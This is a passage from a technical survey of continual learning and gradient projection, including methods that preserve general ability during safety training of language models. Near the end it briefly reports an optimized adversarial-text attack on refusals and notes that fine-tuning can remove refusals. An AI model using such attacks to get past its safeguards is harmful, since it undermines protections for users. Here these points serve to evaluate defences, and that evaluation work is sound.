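| EWC | penalty | 10.0% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 26.2% | 28.7% |

The better replay methods lead in every column. GPM beats both penalty methods on CIFAR and the five datasets but falls below them on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. TRGP's rescaling doesn't help here, probably because it needs the task's identity to select the right matrices.

Li and colleagues attribute the very low scores in the single-pass test mainly to the networks having too little training to fit the new data, so the scores do not measure forgetting alone. GPM does far better on the five datasets, perhaps because a network can easily distinguish a photograph from a handwritten digit, which narrows the choice of classes. Mixing the classes removes some of this help and lowers GPM's score by 7 points.

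Methods that share code can also differ in the resources they use. In the checks against original results, GPM ran on a small network and stored no images, while ER-ACE used an 18-layer network and could store 10,000. In a separate test with fixed memory budgets, the accuracy of iCaRL, a replay method, rose on CIFAR-10 from about 35% with 4 MB to over 90% with 100 MB. At one byte per colour value, 100 MB holds about 32,500 of the 50,000 training images, so replay with that budget comes close to joint training.

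### The temporary drop at a task switch

When a network starts a new task, its accuracy on earlier tasks often falls sharply and then recovers. Researchers call this the stability gap, and measuring accuracy only at the end of each task can miss it. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes the stability gap from final forgetting, since a network can recover completely by the end of the task.

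Hess and colleagues showed that the drop occurs even when the network trains on all the old data along with the new. On five tasks made from CIFAR-100, such a network ended with an average accuracy of 52.4%, but its accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen to an average low of 42.9% during training.

This probably happens because the network has just converged on the old tasks when training switches to the new task, so the gradient of the old tasks' loss is close to zero. The joint gradient therefore points in almost the same direction as the new task's gradient, and the first steps resemble training without replay. Old examples correct the updates substantially only after their loss has risen.

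GEM is vulnerable for the same reason, since it tests for conflict with the old loss gradient. On three rotated-digit tasks, GEM and ordinary replay both finished with about 92% accuracy. But GEM's accuracy on earlier tasks had dropped to an average low of 43.6%, compared with 83.1% for replay.

The optimizer can make the drop much deeper. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) tested several optimizers on split MNIST with 1,000 stored examples. SGD and Adam both finished with 98% accuracy, but the average low was 94% with SGD and 49% with Adam. Resetting Adam at each switch raised its average low to 82%. Adam's accuracy probably drops further because it divides its steps by past gradient sizes, which are tiny at the end of a task, so its first steps on the next task are very large. On harder image benchmarks, the small memory caused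 so much lasting forgetting that the temporary drop was difficult to see.

Introducing the new task gradually also reduces the drop. *Loss Smoothing* does this by raising the weight of new examples from zero to its full value over a period of training.

The drop also occurs outside image classification. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it in all four algorithms it tested on agents that learn by trial and error, even when the agents kept their old experience and the optimizer's state. The study also evaluated networks on the straight line between the weights before and after a period of training. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along this line, although it had dropped steeply on the path that training took.

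### Adding projection to replay

Hess and colleagues had hoped gradient projection would keep training on such a route. They applied GEM's projection to the joint loss over old and new examples instead of the new task's loss alone. They pre-registered the study, publishing their hypotheses and experimental plan before running the experiments. They predicted that a better optimization routine would reduce the temporary drop, and that a smaller drop would make learning more efficient and improve final accuracy.

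Hess and colleagues used two domain-incremental benchmarks, rotated MNIST with three tasks and Domain CIFAR-100 with five, and two class-incremental benchmarks, split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and split miniImageNet with twenty. The networks had a single output layer, and the memory held up to 100 examples per class. They measured accuracy after every training step and repeated each experiment five times. The table lists the average minimum accuracy on earlier tasks, then the final accuracy, for training with several passes through the data.

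| Benchmark | Replay | Replay + A-GEM | Replay + GEM | All old data | All old data + GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 / 91.9% | 82.5 / 91.8% | 84.1 / 93.7% | 86.7 / 97.5% | 87.5 / 97.8% |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 33.2 / 48.6% | 34.0 / 48.6% | 7.2 / 23.9% | 42.9 / 52.4% | 42.2 / 52.6% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4 / 22.8% | 12.1 / 22.4% | 0.0 / 7.1% | 22.5 / 32.2% | 2.8 / 16.5% |
| Split miniImageNet | 8.6 / 16.9% | 8.3 / 16.9% | 0.0 / 4.7% | 16.5 / 28.1% | 0.0 / 3.3% |

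GEM's projection helped a little on rotated MNIST but made results much worse in most of the photographic tests. A-GEM's projection made almost no difference in any test, and adding it to two stronger replay methods brought no consistent gain. The single-pass runs on photographs were meant to test the prediction about learning efficiency, but they couldn't do so properly because they showed no clear drop to begin with. GEM took four times as long to train as replay alone, while A-GEM added about 4% to the training time.

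A-GEM had little effect partly because it rarely intervened. On task $t$, the joint gradient was

$$g_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac1t\, g + \left(1-\tfrac1t\right) g_{\text{old}} ,$$

where $g$ comes from the new examples and $g_{\text{old}}$ from the replayed ones. A-GEM projects only if $g_{\text{joint}}^\top g_{\text{old}}$ is negative, which requires

$$g^\top g_{\text{old}} < -(t-1)\,\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2 .$$

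By the fifth task, the part of the new gradient that points opposite to the old gradient must be more than four times as long as the old gradient. This never happened in one single-pass experiment on Domain CIFAR-100.

GEM's collapse had a different cause, a setting in the original software called $\gamma$ that forces a minimum amount of each old gradient into the update whenever any old task conflicts with the new one. Hess and colleagues used the standard value of 0.5. In follow-up runs on Domain CIFAR-100, the collapse came later with smaller values and disappeared below 0.05, whereas on rotated MNIST larger values gave better results. The failure on photographs is evidence against that setting more than against projection in general.

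Hess and colleagues did not test orthogonal projection on layer inputs, the method behind GPM and OWM. They chose GEM partly because it restricts learning less. Their results provide little evidence about input projection, because its protection does not depend on the old loss gradient. When old inputs lie inside the protected subspace, every layer's response to them stays fixed at every step, so the scores of old classes should not drop temporarily. Imperfect protection could still allow a temporary drop, and measuring accuracy after every step would show how large it is.

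An input shield can also stop a layer from learning from replay. The gradient from a replayed example is $\delta z^\top$, where $z$ is an old layer input. If $z$ lies in the protected subspace, the shield removes this gradient, and the layer learns nothing from the example. Saha and colleagues suggest combining GPM with a small amount of replay, but the replayed examples could help only where the shield is soft, incomplete or absent. Shen and colleagues avoid this conflict when they combine OWM with replay, because they use replay only to train the output layer.

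## Shielding in large pre-trained models

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on smaller datasets. To preserve the model's general ability during fine-tuning, gradient shielding has to treat pre-training as the earlier task, and computing the projection requires layer inputs or gradients from the pre-training data. Users of a downloaded model usually have neither, because developers seldom release that data.

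Trillions of pre-training inputs almost certainly use every direction of a layer to some extent, so exact protection would block all further learning even if the data were available. A practical method has to choose which directions matter most, and without the data it must identify them some other way.

### A reference dataset

The simplest substitute is a small public dataset that covers the abilities worth keeping. Two methods use such data to protect general ability during safety training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) records layer inputs for 1,000 examples of commonsense questions, mathematics and code, and keeps weight changes away from the directions of those inputs. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 examples and keeps weight changes away from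 the gradients of the loss on them.

Using a reference dataset assumes that the model's other abilities rely on the same directions as the examples. Suppose the examples are all in English and the model can also translate Swahili. If Swahili text activates directions that the English examples do not, the projector does not remove updates along those directions. Fine-tuning could then damage the translations while the loss on the reference examples stays the same.

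### Weak directions of the existing weights

NuSA-CL, the method from *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, needs no data at all. It applies the SVD to each weight matrix, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are now directions in the layer's input, the columns of $U$ are directions in its output, and each singular value measures how strongly the layer responds along a pair of them. NuSA-CL sets aside the strongest pairs, which hold 95% of the total squared singular values, and uses up to 128 of the remaining ones for the new task:

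$$\Delta W = U_n M V_n^\top .$$

Only the small matrix $M$ changes during training. After each task, NuSA-CL adds $\Delta W$ to the weights and repeats the SVD for the next one.

The method assumes that earlier inputs hardly use the directions to which the layer responds weakly. For an old input $z$ the response changes by $U_n M V_n^\top z$, which is zero for every $M$ only if $z$ has no component along $V_n$. A singular value does not reveal whether that is so, since a layer can respond weakly to a direction because it has learned to ignore it. For example, suppose a layer has the weights

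$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

and an old input is $(1,5)$, where the second entry is the brightness of an irrelevant background. The output is $(2,0)$. NuSA-CL regards the second direction as weak, so a new task may raise the bottom-right weight to 1, and the output becomes $(2,5)$. A projector built from the old input would have blocked this change.

The paper proves a bound on the inner product of $W$ and $\Delta W$, but notes that the bound concerns the weights, not the function the network computes. In the example, the inner product is zero, but the output changes by 5. The bound is also too small by a factor of up to $\sqrt r$, where $r$ is the number of rows of $M$, because the proof uses the wrong norm.

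The experimental results are more encouraging. The experiments use CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and can therefore classify pictures from a list of class names without training on those classes. The model trains on eleven image datasets in sequence, including aircraft, food and satellite photographs. The table's third column gives accuracy on datasets the model had not yet trained on, which shows how much of its original ability survived.

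| Method | Stored besides the model | Accuracy on datasets still to come | Final accuracy on all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | nothing | 44.6% | 77.3% |
| LoRA | nothing | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| NuSA-CL | nothing | 68.6% | 82.8% |
| InfLoRA | 9 MB of gradient directions | 66.2% | 83.6% |
| ZSCL | 10.5 GB of data and an old model | 68.1% | 83.6% |

The original CLIP averages 69.4% on the ten datasets used for the third column. NuSA-CL therefore lost less than one point of CLIP's original ability, while ordinary LoRA lost 5.5. InfLoRA, which projects adapter updates away from directions that earlier fine-tuning tasks used, did slightly better than NuSA-CL in the last column but lost more of the original ability.

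The constraint matters. When $U_n$ and $V_n$ were also allowed to change during training, accuracy on datasets the model had not yet been trained on fell from 68.6% to 62.6%. The adapters' starting directions also made a difference. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 2.6 points when adapters started in the weakest directions of the weights, 4.4 points in the strongest and 4.6 points in random ones. The strongest directions were no worse than random ones, so singular values seem to be only a rough guide to what earlier inputs use.

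NuSA-CL also performed well on a longer sequence, with CIFAR-100 split into 50 steps of two classes each. After the last step, it scored 71.9% when choosing among all 100 classes, compared with 65.9% for the original CLIP and 18.9% for full fine-tuning.

### Estimated pre-training gradients

In *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the pre-trained model to generate a substitute for its training text. They are a different group from the one that developed Adam-NSCL. Their method, EOUPCT, trains low-rank adapters and repeats the following steps.

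1. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ of the new task's loss.
2. Put a trainable soft prompt in front of the original model and generate a short sequence. Each position holds a weighted mixture of word vectors instead of a single word, so that gradients can flow back to the prompt.
3. Measure the mean squared difference between the original and the current model's internal representations of this sequence. Call it $L_{\text{pre}}$.
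4. Adjust the prompt so that a trial step on the new task would raise $L_{\text{pre}}$ as much as possible, with a penalty for repeating gradients found during earlier tasks.
5. Compute $g_{\text{pre}} = \nabla L_{\text{pre}}$, and project both gradients away from stored gradients of earlier fine-tuning tasks.
6. If the two gradients conflict, subtract the conflicting part from $g_{\text{new}}$, as A-GEM does. Update the adapters with the sum of both gradients.

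Adding $g_{\text{pre}}$ to the update pulls the model back towards its original behaviour on the generated sequence. This is a form of replay, so EOUPCT's results do not measure the effect of projection alone. At the start of fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model is identical to the original, so $L_{\text{pre}}$ and its gradient are both zero, and the projection has nothing to remove until the model has started to drift.

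The theory behind EOUPCT assumes that for every real pre-training text, some prompt produces a sequence on which the model forgets nearly as much. If the search finds the worst such sequence and training keeps the loss on it below $\varepsilon$, average forgetting is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the approximation error. Although a prompt cannot cover all of pre-training, Wang and colleagues argue that it needs to cover only the part that the current task could make the model forget.

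Very short sequences may not achieve even that. Wang and colleagues tried lengths of up to 32 positions and found that performance levelled off there. An ability that appears only in long texts, such as keeping track of characters through a story, might not show up in 32 positions. Fine-tuning could then damage it while $L_{\text{pre}}$ stayed low. The search could also miss the worst sequence, in which case the bound would not hold.

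They tested the method on 15 text tasks, including summarization, dialogue and sentiment analysis, in three orders. The table shows results for the largest model from each of three families. ROUGE measures how closely the generated text matches a reference answer. The loss of general knowledge is the drop in accuracy on nine subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaged over three groups of subjects. O-LoRA gives each task its own adapter and keeps the adapters orthogonal to one another.

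| Model | ROUGE: LoRA | O-LoRA | EOUPCT | General knowledge lost: LoRA | O-LoRA | EOUPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 5.2 points | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 36.7 | 44.6 | 50.2 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 40.8 | 45.2 | 53.9 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 3.0 |

EOUPCT did best in both respects on all three models. The LoRA columns also show that freezing the original weights does not preserve general knowledge, because the adapter still adds to the layer's output for every input.

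On Qwen3-4B, the full EOUPCT method lost 0.7 points on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects. It lost 3.0 points without the projection against $g_{\text{pre}}$ and 4.1 without the projection against earlier fine-tuning tasks, while ordinary LoRA lost 4.5. Protecting the earlier fine-tuning tasks seems to matter at least as much for general knowledge as the estimated gradients do. No run in the ablation kept the projection but left $g_{\text{pre}}$ out of the update, so the contribution of the replay-like part is unknown. EOUPCT took about twice as long to train as LoRA.

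### Projection inside low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters make projection cheaper because they have far fewer weights. LoRA keeps $W$ frozen and computes

$$(W + BA)\,x ,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and $r = 16$, the two matrices hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Each stored gradient is therefore 128 times smaller.

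For an old input $z$, the adapter contributes $BAz$. Training $B$ changes this contribution whenever $Az$ is not zero, even if every update to $A$ is orthogonal to $z$. Protecting old inputs exactly therefore requires the rows of $A$ to lie in the free subspace from the start.

Meng protects the directions of earlier tasks' loss gradients in the space of adapter weights. Before each new task, a "wake-up" phase trains a temporary copy of the model for a few steps on a small set of stored examples from earlier tasks. The algorithm records the adapter gradients during this phase, extracts their main directions with the SVD, and discards the copy. It then trains the real model on the new task, removing those directions from every gradient. The stored examples come from earlier fine-tuning tasks, so the method doesn't directly protect what the model learned in pre-training.

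Meng's protected model scored within two points of ordinary sequential training on stance detection and Python code, and a control run suggests that differences this small are noise. The control included the wake-up phase but no projection afterwards. In the published algorithm, wake-up changes only the temporary copy, so the control should have matched sequential training, but it scored 12 points lower on stance detection and 2 points lower on code. On the other two tasks, the protected model scored lower than sequential training on meeting summaries (27.0 against 29.7 ROUGE) and the same on science questions (73%).

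### Compressing the record of past updates

*FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the protected directions rather than the model. It is an optimizer based on Muon, which gives all the singular directions of the momentum matrix equal strength. FOGO multiplies each row of the resulting update by a fixed random matrix of $\pm 1$ entries, suitably scaled, which shortens the row from $n$ entries to $d$.

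Random compression of this kind roughly preserves angles. After compression to $d$ dimensions, two perpendicular directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.05 if $d$ is 400, regardless of the original dimension $n$. So the memory can stay small even for very wide layers, but protection becomes approximate.

FOGO groups the compressed rows into clusters and stores the centre of each. When a task ends, it freezes the most important centres. During later tasks, it subtracts each row's component along every frozen centre, unless the row and centre are nearly perpendicular. To apply this correction to the weights, it finds a small full-length change whose compressed version approximately matches the correction. FOGO also makes milder corrections within a task so that frequent kinds of example do not outweigh rare ones.

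This is more similar to layer-input projection than it may look, because the rows of past updates point along directions that past inputs used. But FOGO starts recording only at fine-tuning, so its memory contains nothing from pre-training.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the adapters of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, in turn on ten types of question, such as counting, colour and location. Only the optimizer differed between runs.

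| Optimizer | Average accuracy | Forgetting, summed over the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 60.68% | 18.12 points |
| Muon | 60.86% | 17.39 |
| FOGO | 62.50% | 7.14 |

Muon alone barely helped here, so the memory probably accounts for most of the gain. But switching from Adam to Muon produced about two thirds of FOGO's improvement in an experiment where a pre-trained image network learned photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in turn. Forgetting fell from 15.5 points with Adam to 9.4 with Muon and 6.8 with FOGO. FOGO's memory took 0.55 MB, compared with 57.4 MB for a replay buffer.

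Nguyen and colleagues consider the cluster centres insufficient for a network that trains from scratch and never sees old data again, because they protect only a few individual directions. In this case, FOGO uses an uncompressed memory. It accumulates the covariance of the update rows and blocks its main directions, up to half of the total. On ten-task split CIFAR-100, this version scored 72.05% (± 1.33), compared with 70.67% (± 0.46) for GPM, with about the same amount of memory.

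### Projection for an optimizer that acts on whole matrices

Of all updates whose largest singular value is at most $\eta$, Muon takes the one that lowers the loss fastest to first order. *Muon-OGD* adds protected directions to this problem. For a momentum matrix $G$ and protected matrices $C_i$, it looks for the update $\Delta$ that solves

$$\min_\Delta\ \langle G,\Delta\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \le \eta,\quad \langle C_i,\Delta\rangle = 0 .$$

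The version the paper tests uses the constraint $U^\top\Delta V = 0$, where $U$ and $V$ hold the strongest singular directions of the pre-trained model.

Deleting the protected part of $G$ and then running Muon would not satisfy this constraint. Suppose the top-left entry of a small layer is protected and the momentum is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 2\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Replacing the 5 with 0 and applying Muon gives

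$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.32 & 0.95\\ 0.95 & 0.32\end{pmatrix},$$

so the protected entry would change after all. Muon-OGD instead looks for a replacement value that makes Muon's output zero in that position. Here the value is 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For larger layers, the algorithm adjusts these values by gradient descent. One or two adjustments per training step are enough in practice, according to the paper, although the constraint then holds only approximately.

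Like NuSA-CL, Muon-OGD assumes that the strong directions of the weights are the ones to protect, but it blocks less. It blocks only changes that connect a strong input direction to a strong output direction. If half the directions on each side count as strong, it blocks a quarter of all possible changes, whereas NuSA-CL would block at least three quarters. The response to an old input along a strong direction can therefore still change along weak output directions.

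The table gives final average accuracy for four task sequences. TRACE is a varied set of instruction-following tasks. The closest comparison is with OSFT and Sculpting Subspaces, in the third column, which also protect strong singular directions but measure updates in the ordinary way.

| Model and tasks | Sequential fine-tuning | OSFT or Sculpting Subspaces | Muon-OGD | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
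| T5-Large, 5 text classification tasks | 28.5% | 75.9% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| T5-Large, 15 language tasks | 7.4% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, TRACE | 23.0% | 48.4% | 49.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code, then mathematics, then medicine | 36.6% | 40.9% | 43.8% | – |

Muon-OGD led the closest method by 0.7 to 3.0 points, but the 0.7-point lead on 15 tasks is smaller than the reported spread of 1.5 points. The comparisons do not include Muon without the constraint. Since Muon by itself reduced forgetting in Nguyen and colleagues' image experiment, part of the lead may come from the optimizer. The protection also failed on code with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, where accuracy fell from 18.4% to 14.9% by the end of the sequence, about the same final score as without protection (15.0%).

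### Safety training as the new task

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it often lowers its scores on unrelated tests, an effect known as the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues treat part of this loss as forgetting, with safety as the new task and general ability as the old one. They acknowledge that other causes, such as unsuitable training data or badly calibrated refusals, may contribute.

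OGPSA uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. It computes the gradient of the loss on each set and removes both directions from the safety gradient, using the same projection as OGD. It recomputes its reference gradients as the weights change, as A-GEM does, but unlike A-GEM it always projects, even when the safety gradient would have improved the reference tasks. Removing two directions from a space with billions of dimensions leaves almost all of it open to safety training, but the projection is guaranteed to protect only the average loss on the two sets, and only to first order.

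Sun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first taught the models to imitate the refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made refusals more likely relative to unsafe answers. The table shows averages for their four safety tests and six general tests. It also lists two of the general tests separately, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions.

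| Model | Version | Safety tests | General tests | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Original | 62.7% | 49.3% | 67.3% | 1.9% |
| | Safety training, no projection | 79.7% | 43.1% | 43.3% | 0.3% |
| | Safety training with OGPSA | 80.0% | 47.9% | 57.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 55.8% | 56.9% | 64.3% | 3.3% |
| | Safety training, no projection | 88.4% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 0.5% |
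| | Safety training with OGPSA | 87.8% | 55.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |

OGPSA recovered about three quarters of the general ability that Llama lost and nearly two thirds of what Qwen lost. Average safety barely changed, but individual safety scores changed more. With projection, Llama refused 45.8% of toxic requests from real conversations, down from 59.4% without it, while its score on questions involving stereotypes rose from 72.6% to 88.1%.

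The paper's headline figure, the average relative change across all ten tests, overstates the benefit. Adding OGPSA raises it from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of those 8.8 points, because a difference of 2.5 percentage points is large relative to the original score of 3.3%. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire gain. Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual scores alongside the average.

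Mixing 10,000 general examples into Qwen's safety training preserved general ability nearly as well as OGPSA, with a score of 54.1%, but the average safety score was only 73.7%. The supervised stage also took longer, at 4 hours 5 minutes with the extra data, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes with neither. GPM and OGPSA performed similarly when each was used in the supervised stage alone. GPM scored 54.5% on the general tests and 83.6% on safety, while OGPSA scored 55.7% and 83.1%.

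To check whether projection made the refusals easier to break, Sun and colleagues also attacked Qwen with text optimized to bypass them. The attack succeeded on 26% of attempts against the model trained with SFT and OGPSA, compared with 32% without projection. After DPO, it succeeded on 24% with projection and 54% without. They did not test attacks designed against OGPSA itself.

### Safety through reinforcement learning

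Niu and colleagues apply projection to reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a separate classifier rates their safety. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. This algorithm, GRPO, normally includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Their method, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), drops the penalty and projects the gradients instead.

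Before training, NSPO runs its 1,000 reference examples through the model and collects the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. It applies the SVD to $KK^\top$ and treats directions with an eigenvalue below 0.0005 as free for updates. This is Adam-NSCL's approach with a fixed cutoff. If each example had 100 tokens (words or parts of words), $K$ would have 100,000 columns, far more than the layer has inputs, so the protection is probably approximate.

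The first three scores in the table are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. The others measure mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and instruction following (AlpacaEval). The DPO runs use safety labels but no projection.

| Model | Version | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | ALERT | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 7.5% | 34.2% | 3.8% | 75.4% | 27.6% | 96.2% |
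| | DPO | 5.7% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 62.6% | 22.9% | 93.6% |
| | NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 1.0% | 76.4% | 27.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 13.8% | 41.9% | 8.6% | 81.7% | 74.8% | 94.4% |
| | DPO | 18.3% | 40.9% | 9.6% | 80.7% | 74.3% | 94.5% |
| | NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.8% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 94.3% |

NSPO made both models much safer and left most general scores within a point of the original. This table does not isolate the effect of the projection, because DPO is a different training algorithm. Comparing NSPO with GRPO is a more direct test. GRPO without the penalty or the projection produced a safe model that had lost much of its general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability, but much of the safety was lost. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability, although its weights moved further from the original than in either GRPO run.

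Projection was also faster than the penalty, which requires running the original model alongside the one being trained. On Llama3-8B, a training step took 85 seconds with NSPO, 108 with the usual penalty, and 81 with neither.

### Can a small reference set stand for general ability?

The evidence so far suggests that a reference set protects the abilities it samples. Sun and colleagues varied OGPSA's reference set during DPO on Qwen2.5-7B.

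| Reference examples | SimpleQA | HHH | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no projection) | 1.6% | 87.5% | 63.2% | 73.4% |
| Helpful answers | 1.9% | 88.7% | 62.5% | 73.2% |
| Truthful answers | 3.2% | 87.5% | 61.7% | 74.4% |
| Both, as separate directions | 3.4% | 90.7% | 63.4% | 72.8% |

Truthful examples protected factual answers, but helpful examples did little for them. Neither set raised the IFEval score. After both stages of safety training, Qwen scored lower on MMLU with OGPSA (70.6%) than without it (72.1%), although its average over all general tests was higher with OGPSA.

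The number of examples seems to matter less than their variety. Fifty examples per set protected the SimpleQA score as well as 200. Keeping the reference gradients up to date mattered more. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, the SimpleQA score fell back to 1.5%. Differences of two or three points on the other tests may be noise, since the paper reports the HHH score for supervised training with OGPSA on Qwen2.5-7B as 90.0% in one table and 87.1% in another.

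Niu and colleagues also found that a mixture of commonsense, mathematics and code preserved general ability better than any one of them. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved more ability but made the model less safe. They attribute this to a smaller free subspace. Part of the effect arises because $KK^\top$ sums over the examples instead of averaging them. Doubling the number of examples doubles the eigenvalues, so fewer directions fall below the fixed cutoff even if the new examples resemble the old ones.

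NSPO's reference set takes its mathematics problems from GSM8K, one of the benchmarks in the table, so its tests are not independent of the reference set. A stricter test would measure abilities that the reference examples do not cover, such as other languages or long documents. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, a common side effect of safety training. Sun and colleagues used XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect such refusals, but ran only its harmful prompts.

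### Keeping later fine-tuning from eroding safety

The reverse problem arises when someone fine-tunes a safety-trained model for another purpose and wants to keep its refusals, which makes safety the earlier task. The main experiments on OGPSA and NSPO do not test this because safety training is their final stage. The TRACE experiment with Muon-OGD started from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which had safety training, but it reports task accuracy and forgetting, not refusals.

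A direct test would record layer inputs or output gradients on harmful prompts that the model refuses, fine-tune the model on ordinary data with and without the projection, and count refusals before and after. Output gradients may be the better choice because harmful and harmless requests often share most of their wording, and thus many of their layer inputs. Blocking updates along those input directions could also keep the model from learning useful answers. Either projection could prevent only accidental damage, since anyone who wants to remove the refusals can fine-tune the model without it.
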